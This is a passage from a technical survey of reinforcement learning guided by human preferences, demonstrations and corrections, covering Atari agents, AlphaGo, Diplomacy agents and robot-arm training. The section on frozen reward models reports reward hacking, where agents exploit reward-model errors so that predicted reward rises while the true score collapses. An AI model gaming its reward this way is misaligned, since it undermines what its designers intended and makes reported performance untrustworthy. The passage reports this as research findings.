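The Atari games were harder. Agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward in Beamrider and Pong. They approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never came close in Space Invaders and Breakout. The contractors' 5,500 labels per game usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps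 because short clips of that game are confusing.

The exception was Enduro, a racing game in which the player earns points by overtaking. An agent that drives at random seldom passes a car, so the standard algorithm learned little from the true score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels did better. But each result with human labels comes from a single run, so the comparison for any one game is uncertain.

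The method also worked for a goal that had no ready-made reward. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright using 900 comparisons, which they gave in under an hour.

### Adding demonstrations

An agent learns nothing from comparisons of its behavior if it never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with long stretches between rewards, nearly every pair of early clips is a tie. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues addressed this by first training the agent on recordings of a person playing (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). They also note that comparisons are a slow way to communicate, since a person can supply only a few hundred bits per hour.

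Their agent uses DQfD, an algorithm that Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. It learns from recordings and then continues by trial and error. Ordinary Q-learning does badly on recordings alone because they show only what happened after the action the player took, so the network's values for the other actions are arbitrary. Q-learning moves each value towards the highest value in the next state, which may be one of the arbitrary ones, and so spreads the error to earlier states.

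DQfD adds a *margin loss* that keeps the other actions' values below the demonstrator's:

loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E).

Here a_E is the action the demonstrator took, and m(a) is zero for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the demonstrator moved left, and the network values left at 2.0, right at 2.5 and firing at 1.0. Adding the margin gives 2.0, 3.3 and 1.8, so the loss is 3.3 − 2.0 = 1.3. Training raises the value of left and lowers that of right until the loss reaches zero, which happens when the value of left is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action.

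DQfD trains on the Q-learning loss at the same time, so that values in successive states stay consistent and the agent can later improve on the demonstrator. It also keeps the demonstrations in memory permanently. Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using the true score. Over the first million steps, it did better than a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 games, and it eventually beat the best demonstration in 14. Imitation alone never matched the demonstrator's best game. Demonstrations were less useful in Bowling, where DQfD averaged 97 points, about half of Deep TAMER's score.

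Ibarz and colleagues replaced the true score in DQfD with a reward model. Training went as follows:

1. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine games, and the agent learned to imitate them.
2. The agent played, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from its play, each clip about 1.7 seconds long.
3. The reward model trained on these labels, and the agent trained on the demonstrations again, now with predicted rewards attached.
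4. The agent then went through 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. After a round, the annotator could compare new clips and the reward model was updated, with fewer new labels as training went on.

The full schedule used 6,800 labels, which would take a person about nine hours at the 750 labels per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. Shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In some runs, a program added as many as 1,000 labels by pairing the agent's early clips with demonstration clips and marking the demonstration as better.

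The next table compares average scores. The learned-reward agents were trained with demonstrations, automatic labels and the full schedule of synthetic labels. The imitation scores are from experiments by Hester and colleagues, and the rest are from Ibarz and colleagues.

| Game | Demonstrator | Imitation only | DQfD, learned reward | DQfD, true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
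| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues report that their method beat imitation in seven of the nine games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. The count depends on the condition, and they also report that the method beat imitation in every game but Private Eye, and in six games under every condition. Imitation was a weak baseline, however. It scored −20 in Pong, one point above the minimum, and in Seaquest both imitation and the learned reward produced less than 1% of the demonstrator's score.

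Agents trained on the learned reward did worse than agents trained on the true score in seven games. One reason is that a comparison records which clip is better but not by how much. Someone who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same label as someone who prefers 11 to 10. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward model failed to capture how much more the player earns by bringing a full load of divers to the surface than by shooting enemies. The researchers had also hidden the ends of games from the agent and replaced them with a small penalty, so the agent could stay underwater shooting until its air ran out and still earn more than it lost.

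Demonstrations helped most where exploration was hard. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they received. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, improved performance significantly. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. They hurt performance in Enduro because the demonstrator played poorly. An agent trained on that game with the full schedule of synthetic labels and no demonstrations scored 1,600, compared with 1,200 in the table.

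### The runs behind the superhuman claim

Ibarz and colleagues describe their agents as "strictly superhuman" in Pong and Enduro, where "human" refers to the tester who recorded the demonstrations. This tester averaged −8 in Pong, never beating the computer opponent, and scored between 383 and 803 in Enduro. Hester and colleagues' agent, trained on the true score without demonstrations, reached about 17 in Pong and 2,200 in Enduro, so standard RL could already beat this player easily.

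In most runs, a synthetic oracle rather than a human compared the clips, using the true game score. Ibarz and colleagues acknowledge that this made the score indirectly available to the agent, but add that the labels covered less than 1% of its experience. The abstract's phrase "without using game rewards" is therefore accurate only in the sense that the agent did not receive the rewards directly, since most of the labels were based on the score.

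The claim of superhuman play in Pong depends on the runs with synthetic feedback. Ibarz and colleagues write that Enduro was the only game in which agents were superhuman in every condition, and that a very small amount of synthetic feedback solved Pong in any set-up. The Pong agents that failed to beat the demonstrator must therefore have been trained on human labels. The claim for Enduro also holds for agents trained on human labels, but the player they beat was weak.

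The average of 85 in Breakout also exceeds the demonstrator's best score of 79, but Ibarz and colleagues don't count it as superhuman. Scores varied widely between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered how to tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball around behind them.

The choice of RL algorithm could matter as much as the labels. When Ibarz and colleagues left out the demonstrations, their agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, while Christiano and colleagues' agent scored 0 with a similar number of synthetic labels. In Beamrider, however, Ibarz and colleagues' agent scored 3,000 and Christiano and colleagues' agent scored 10,000.

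### Why people's labels did worse

Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no RL experience to label clips for all nine games, using the two longer schedules. In most games their labels worked about as well as the oracle's. They worked better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. The annotators may have been following instructions. Christiano and colleagues' guide to Breakout began with hitting the ball and only then mentioned breaking the bricks, and Ibarz and colleagues say they gave similar instructions to judge only what a clip shows. A 1.7-second clip will also often show a hit but not its result.

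In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked clips down when the character died, although the game deducts no points for a death, and the agent became passive. Annotators also gave wrong labels between 5% and 10% of the time. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to the oracle's labels, scores fell only slightly in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge.

The contractors also labelled clips less often than the oracle, about every six hours (12 rounds of training) instead of after every round. In that time the agent took 1.2 million steps with an outdated reward model. This delay, rather than people's judgement, may explain some of the gap between human and synthetic labels. The human results also come from single runs.

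In games that require exploration, the contractors' labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same useless behaviour, even though people can see where the agent ought to go. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. An agent rewarded for walking towards a ladder, for example, could go back and forth forever, like the one in Klassen's lecture, and this agent had no game score to lead it elsewhere.

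Ibarz and colleagues see this as support for MacGlashan and colleagues' view that people are bad at shaping rewards. But the evidence is mixed, because people's hints helped in Ant, in Christiano and colleagues' version of Enduro, and probably in Beamrider. In Enduro, an agent that keeps making progress towards passing cars will eventually pass some, which is the goal of the game. Walking towards a ladder earns nothing in itself, so a reward for it is easier to exploit.

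Demonstrations avoided this problem. They also showed the agent where to go, but they showed a complete route that ended in points, and the agent couldn't earn more by repeating the first part.

### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether agents learn better from a fully trained reward model than from one that is still being trained. They took the reward model from their most successful run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed.

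This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects a high reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. A reward model is reliable only for situations like those in its labelled clips. The new agent reached other situations, found some where the predicted reward was too high, and learned to seek them out. Ibarz and colleagues also found that the models matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. If a model gives a reward slightly too early, for example just before the character picks up a key, an agent could gain more by hovering near the key than by taking it.

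Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong when they collected all their labels at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Ibarz and colleagues reply that continuing feedback corrects the problem. Once an agent starts to exploit an error in the reward model, clips of the exploit appear among the comparisons, the annotator rates them lower, and the reward model changes. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. With continuing feedback, the true score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels contained errors, but these drops were temporary.

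The reply is convincing for synthetic labels, since an oracle that reads the true score will detect any exploit that lowers the score within a clip. It is weaker for human labels, because the agents that dropped the ball in Pong and Breakout did so while people were still giving feedback. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what the annotators wanted and what the game scored, and don't call it reward hacking. More labels of the same kind would not have corrected it, because the reward model was already predicting the annotators' preferences.

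### Human and synthetic preferences since 2018

Researchers still mainly use synthetic labels to test preference learning in control tasks. *CueLearner* (2025), which trains agents with corrective hints, uses people only in a final experiment with a real robot, explaining that human annotators would be impractical for the number of runs required. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only an oracle in its main experiments and includes labels from real people only in an appendix. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users with different tastes and adds artificial mistakes to their answers. Random mistakes poorly represent the errors of the annotators in Pong, who consistently valued the wrong thing.

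The few direct comparisons of human and synthetic labels give mixed results. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected 2,000 comparisons per game from crowd workers and trained agents on fixed Atari recordings, without letting them play. In Breakout, agents scored 33.5 with human labels and 3.0 with synthetic labels, the reverse of what Ibarz and colleagues found. In Boxing and Enduro, human labels were ahead by about two points, well within the variation between runs. Agents trained on the true reward scored 79.9 in Breakout, although the paper describes the agents trained on human labels as comparable to them.

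In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) also trained agents on fixed recordings. Their method starts with only ten labelled pairs of clips and uses a video-recognition network to extend those labels to thousands of similar pairs. Across seven sets of recordings of simulated robots, agents' scores averaged 78.6 with synthetic labels and 75.5 with human ones. For the four robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door, four people without a robotics background provided the human labels, and scores with the two kinds of labels differed by less than two points.

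The whole difference came from Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. On one set of Walker2d recordings, the score fell from 108.1 with synthetic labels to 90.8 with human ones. Luu and colleagues call this drop slight, but it looks more serious in light of their own checks. The underlying RL algorithm scored 100.7 on the same recordings when every reward was zero, because half of them showed expert walking that the agent could copy. The human labels therefore seem to have been worse for the agent than no reward at all. Results from fixed recordings need careful interpretation, since an agent can score well on good recordings whatever its reward model has learned.

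Some experiments with real people don't isolate the effect of human judgement. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers gave 400 comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm to open a window. The method, which adds a learned correction to a simple hand-written reward, learned faster than PEBBLE, a standard preference-learning algorithm. However, the screen showed the volunteers each clip's total reward as a "soft reference", a number much like the one an oracle would use.

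In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), volunteers chose between candidate reward functions by watching videos of the simulated robots trained on them. Their choices mostly agreed with a synthetic judge's. In one round with a humanoid robot, a volunteer chose the candidate with the second-highest score, 6.36 instead of 6.81, but the reward function still improved in later rounds.

All these comparisons treat the task's true reward as the correct answer. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, examined that assumption for drone stunts, where style matters and no official score exists. A hand-written reward agreed with human judgement on only 60.7% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The 1,000 human labels came from a single annotator, who had also designed the reward, so an oracle based on that reward would often have given answers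 different from the designer's. Some of the disagreement may reflect close calls, because the method deliberately includes pairs on which its reward models disagree.

Merk and colleagues report that their method reached 88.4% of the performance of an agent trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for an earlier preference-learning method. They measured performance with the same reward, so the figure doesn't show how much a person would like the resulting flights.

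## Starting from human play in Go and Diplomacy

The Atari agents that learned from demonstrations had at most a dozen recordings of each game to copy. In Go and in the board game Diplomacy, researchers have had more than 150,000 recorded human games. These records fit the strict definition of prior knowledge better than ratings do, because they existed before anyone built the agent. Researchers have also trained agents for both games without human records, so the two games offer a test of whether an agent needs them to surpass human players.

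### How AlphaGo used human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) presented AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that learned in three stages. Like DQfD, it learned first from recordings and then from practice.

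1. A *policy network* learned to predict the next move in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it picked the human player's move 57.0% of the time. The best previous result was 44.4%.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day of such self-play, it won more than 80% of its games against the original.
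3. A *value network* learned to predict the winner from a given position. When it trained on the human games, it memorised their results and did much worse on new ones. Silver and colleagues therefore trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores many possible continuations and records their results. At each position in the search, the program chooses the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a P of 0.4 starts with a bonus 40 times as large as a move with a P of 0.01, but after 39 tries the two bonuses are equal if the other move is still untried. The policy network therefore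 directs the search towards plausible moves without ruling out the others. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

The P in this formula came from the network trained on human moves. Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with this network than with the self-play version, even though the self-play version was the stronger player. They suggest that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. For judging positions, however, a value network based on the self-play version worked better than one based on the human-trained version.

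In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, 5–0 in a formal match. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games they also played. In March 2016, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### AlphaGo Zero: the same game without the records

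In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing itself, without human games. A single network suggests moves and predicts the winner. Before each move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations, and the moves it tries most often are usually much better than the network's first choices. The network then learns to imitate the search's choices, rather than human moves, and to predict who won, which makes the next search stronger.

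After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same conditions as that match.

That score overstates the effect of leaving out the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same data, the new one was stronger by about 1,200 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent because it used the new design and the same learning algorithm but started from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11.

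| Program | Human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Lee Sedol match) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

Master, which started from human play, had already achieved more than three-quarters of AlphaGo Zero's gain over the Lee Sedol version. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master shows that a program can play superhuman Go without learning from human games, but not that those games made Master weaker, because Master also used some hand-designed inputs that AlphaGo Zero did not.

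To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues also trained the network design from the three-day run to predict human moves. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of moves and AlphaGo Zero's predicted 49.0%. The human-trained network also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and ended up far stronger. The human-trained network never practised against itself, so the comparison shows that self-play beats imitation in Go, but not whether self-play works better when it starts from human play or from random play.

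The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The text says the human-trained network did, but a table at the end gives that network the larger error (0.207 against 0.177).

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences and later abandoned some of them for its own variations. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons. It started with the rules of Go, and its designers used the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. Von Rueden and colleagues' taxonomy also lists such invariances as prior knowledge.

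According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that AIs based on RL can "perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". Two years later, Singh was part of a team that trained a network on more than 150,000 human games of Diplomacy before training it further through self-play (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, *No Press Diplomacy*, 2019).

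### Why self-play was not enough in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time, and a unit can support attacks by its own side or by another player. Only one player can win outright, but players rarely get far without allies. In the *no-press* version the players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. If a game ends in a draw, players share the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres they hold. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3% of the points.

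*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. It was first tested on a two-player variant, France against Austria, which uses the full game's map and movement rules. Top human players could practise against DORA as often as they liked before playing 26 official games against it. DORA scored 87% in those games, or 78% after a correction that reduces the effect of luck.

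In the seven-player game, the same method produced an agent that played well among copies of itself but poorly among other agents. One DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, an agent based on human games, while one SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained a second DORA that differed only in its random starting point. When one of the two played among six copies of the other, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which was outnumbered.

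For example, suppose two allies each have an army next to an enemy province, and one must attack while the other supports it. Either ally can take either role, but if both attack or both support, they won't take the province. Agents that train together will settle on one arrangement, largely by accident. Human players have settled on their own habits, and nothing in self-play leads an agent to the same ones.

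A Go agent doesn't need to know how people play, because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has an equilibrium strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average against any opponent, however strangely that opponent plays. This guarantee doesn't hold in Diplomacy, which has seven players. An agent there can choose sensible moves and still do badly because its neighbours expected different ones.

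The guarantee applies only to a perfect equilibrium strategy, which trained agents only approximate. A program built to exploit the two-player DORA won 90.5% of games against it. But self-play can work well with more than two players, as it has in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate.

### Staying close to human play

If an agent has to fit in with people, one remedy is to penalise it for straying from the way people play. The usual penalty is based on *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a, and τ(a) the probability that a model of human play gives to the same action. Then

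KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)],

where the sum runs over all the actions. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as the agent favours actions that people seldom choose. Human-regularised RL looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(π‖τ).

The weight λ sets how heavily the policy is penalised for departing from human play. For any fixed behaviour by the other players, the best policy makes π(a) proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected reward of action a.

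Suppose a player can support an ally or attack it. The model of human play assigns a probability of 0.8 to supporting and 0.2 to attacking. Attacking has a slightly higher expected score, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for supporting.

- At a high weight of 0.1, the attack's advantage of 0.03 multiplies its human probability by e^0.3, or 1.35. This gives 0.27 for attacking against 0.8 for supporting, and after rescaling the agent attacks 25% of the time.
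- At a low weight of 0.01, the factor is e^3, or 20.1. This gives 4.02 against 0.8, and the agent attacks 83% of the time.

The agent departs from human habits only as far as the added reward outweighs the penalty. An agent that always attacked would have an expected score 0.024 higher than the human mixture, and its KL divergence from that mixture would be ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. The penalty would be 0.161 at the high weight, far more than the gain, and 0.016 at the low weight, less than the gain.

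The formula resembles policy shaping, with the model of human play as the prior and the expected rewards as the evidence. Language model developers also use a KL penalty, usually to keep a model close to its starting version.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applied the penalty to search without any further RL. In chess and Go, the resulting programs predicted human moves better than a network trained only to imitate them, and won more than 85% of their games against it. This may be partly because people look ahead when they play, and search captures some of this lookahead that imitation alone misses.

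### Diplodocus among human players

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built the penalty into self-play. Its agent, Diplodocus, plans each turn by simulating how all seven players would respond to one another. Each simulated player draws a random penalty weight from a range such as 0.0001 to 0.1. Players with a high weight stick to customary moves, while those with a low weight look harder for the best move. Diplodocus chooses its own orders with a weight of only 0.0001, except on the first turn. The human games therefore influence its predictions of other players more than its own choice of orders.

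The researchers compared several agents with the same network design in games against a fixed population of other agents, and tested four of them against people:

| Agent | How it used human games | Score among agents | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Not at all | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | As a starting point only | 15% | – |
| BRBot | As a fixed model of the other players | 18% | 23% |
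| Diplodocus-High | As a starting point and a constant anchor | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range of weights | 29% | 26% |

DNVI started from networks trained on human games and then trained through self-play without a penalty for departing from human play, much as AlphaGo did. It was barely better than DORA. During training, DNVI and DORA both became worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High stayed good at it. Starting from human games helps little in Diplomacy if self-play can then erase what the network learned from them. In Go, the self-taught network was also worse at predicting human moves, but this did not weaken its play.

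The scores among agents may overstate Diplodocus's strength, because five of the eight agents in the population used its own planning method. The tournament with people is a better test. It had 200 games and 62 participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour rather than by result, to discourage them from colluding.

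Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, including the four agents, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo rating and Diplodocus-Low third, with a human player between them. BRBot came sixth and DORA 32nd. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts in this group, but they do not claim to have beaten the best humans. Each agent played only 50 games, and the standard error on both Diplodocus scores is 4 percentage points, while the second-placed human averaged 25% over 13 games. These results also don't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, which learns the best reply to a model of human play and has no penalty on its own moves. They are stronger evidence that Diplodocus outperforms DORA, which scored much lower.

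Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. Each named one of the two Diplodocus agents as both the strongest and the one they would most like to work with, though they disagreed about which. Two of them praised Diplodocus-Low highly, and the third called it "very weak". All three thought DORA played badly. One noticed that it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, which is the sort of mistake an agent would make if it had only played against copies of itself.

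### Tests in other games since 2025

A result from a newer two-player game, Generals.io, supports the lesson from Go. In this online strategy game, each player tries to capture the other's base on a map that is mostly hidden. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for seven days with no human games and a reward only for winning or losing. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial on the public server, and beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

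An earlier agent, which Straka and Schmid had started from expert replays, only reached the top 25. The new agent beat it 22–1, and the one loss was due to a connection failure. The match doesn't isolate the effect of the replays, since the new agent also had a different network and a far faster simulator.

Straka and colleagues did run a controlled test of another kind of prior knowledge, potential-based reward shaping. Agents with shaping led those without it by an average of 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training and 90 points after 48 hours. As with the human-trained Go network, the prior knowledge helped most early in training.

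Unlike Go and Diplomacy, the card game Hanabi is purely cooperative. Players see everyone's cards except their own, rely on a limited number of hints from their partners, and share a score of up to 25. Agents have averaged 24.61 when playing with copies of themselves, but their private codes for giving hints tend to fail with anyone else. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents cooperate with human-like partners. These partners are networks trained to imitate nearly 148,000 human games and then improved through self-play with a KL penalty. They played better than pure imitators and kept to human conventions. Existing methods, with and without human data, still had considerable difficulty playing with them. Because the partners are simulated, good scores with them would still need checking with real people.

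A small amount of human data can also help in driving, which involves fitting in with others. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares simulated drivers that trained by self-play with and without human demonstrations as an anchor. When the drivers trained on 100 maps, one driving score rose from 0.598 without demonstrations to 0.722 with 30 minutes of them, but only to 0.658 with three hours. Training on more maps helped more than adding demonstrations, as drivers that trained on 1,000 maps without demonstrations scored 0.868.

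## Correcting robots by hand while they learn

A robot arm learning to push a memory card into a computer has to make every attempt in real time, so it can't practice nearly as much as AlphaGo Zero, which played 4.9 million games in three days. A clumsy attempt can also damage the parts. Many robots therefore learn by imitation, in which a network copies the actions in a person's demonstrations.

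A robot that learns only by imitation tends to drift, because a small error takes it to a position that no demonstration covered. Its next action there is likely to be worse, and the errors build up. The survey *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* calls this mismatch between training and practice "covariate shift". In 2011 Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the robot acts, an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the robot trains on those answers as well. In HG-DAgger, from 2018, a person watches the robot and takes control when it goes wrong, and the robot learns to imitate these corrections too.

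HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) collects corrections in much the same way but uses RL to learn from them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on physical robots at the University of California, Berkeley. *Science Robotics* published a version of the paper in 2025.

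### How HIL-SERL learns

The operator steers the robot with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that can move and tilt in every direction. Training on a new task goes as follows:

1. The operator performs the task by remote control and clicks a button when it succeeds. This gives about 200 moments labelled as success and 1,000 labelled as failure, and takes around five minutes. A classifier learns from the camera images to tell the two apart.
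2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a *demonstration buffer*.
3. The robot practises, choosing an action ten times a second. Its reward is positive when the classifier detects success and zero otherwise, apart from a small penalty for using the gripper in tasks that involve grasping.
4. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over for a while and then hands back control.
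5. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer, the *RL buffer*. The operator's corrections go into both.
6. The networks train throughout on batches drawn half from each buffer.

Drawing equally from the two buffers gives human actions extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 4,000 steps and the RL buffer holds 32,000, each demonstration step is drawn eight times as often as each step in the RL buffer.

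Q-learning compares the values of all the available actions, which is impossible when an arm can move by any amount in any direction. HIL-SERL therefore trains two networks. The *critic* estimates the action value Q(s, a), and the *actor* is the policy. For each step in a batch, the critic's loss is

[Q(s, a) − (r + γ Q′(s′, a′))]².

Here a′ is an action that the actor would choose in the next state, and Q′ is a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps the target steady. The actor's loss is

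−[Q(s, a) + αH],

where a is now the actor's own choice and H is the *entropy* of its choices, a measure of how random they are. Reducing this loss makes the actor favour actions that the critic values highly while keeping some variety. The system adjusts the weight α automatically.

HIL-SERL treats an operator's correction like any other record of an action and its result. The actor moves towards the corrected action only if the critic learns that it leads to success. Neither the actor's loss nor the critic's rewards copying the operator, whereas DQfD, the Atari algorithm that learned from recordings, had a margin loss that favoured the demonstrator's action.

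Luo and colleagues found that the robot improves faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets it explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the critic's value estimates then become too high and training can become unstable.

### Twelve skills, from memory cards to Jenga

Luo and colleagues trained robots with one or two arms to assemble parts of a computer, an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, pass an object from one arm to the other, fit a timing belt around pulleys, flip an object in a pan, and knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. They tested each skill 100 times. The table shows results for some of the skills and averages for all twelve.

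| Skill | Training (hours) | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds, imitation | Seconds, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Cable clipping | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf top panel | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Object handover | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
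| Jenga whipping | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Object flipping | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average of all twelve | – | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 | 5.4 |

The average success rate doubled from 49.7% to 100%, which is the headline gain of 101%. The robots also worked 1.8 times as fast on average. Every skill except the timing belt took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train. A perfect score in 100 trials is strong evidence of reliability, although a robot that fails 3% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one of every 20 such 100-trial tests.

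Luo and colleagues say they compared methods using the same amount of human data. For ten of the skills, the imitation policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using as many demonstrations and practice episodes as HIL-SERL and roughly as many corrections. For Jenga whipping and object flipping, where corrections are hard to give, the imitation policies were trained on 50 and 200 demonstrations, more than HIL-SERL had. But the two methods did not have quite the same information, because HIL-SERL also learned from people's judgements of success, which imitation does not use.

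The conditions were also fairly narrow. The robot's starting position varied by at most 8 centimetres, and for three skills it was fixed. Luo and colleagues disturbed the robots during some tasks, for example by moving the motherboard or forcing a gripper open, and the robots adjusted or grasped the object again. They present these trials as examples, without success rates.

### What the corrections contributed

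To measure the effect of human help, Luo and colleagues removed it in three of the tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robots never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, they succeeded in 48% of memory card insertions, none of the dashboard assemblies and all of the object flips. The robots therefore needed corrections to succeed reliably at the two tasks that require precise contact, but not at flipping. The experiment did not test corrections alone, so it does not show how much the initial demonstrations matter once an operator is correcting the robot.

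The operator controlled a smaller share of the robot's steps as training went on. Early interventions were long, later ones were brief, and by the end the operator had stopped intervening. With HG-DAgger, the operator's share did not fall steadily.

Operators decide when to step in, so a falling intervention rate reflects their confidence as well as the robot's skill. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), an earlier system called Sirius treats takeovers as evidence of how much people trust the robot. The 100 test trials are stronger evidence that the robots no longer needed help.

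### How a robot can outperform its teacher

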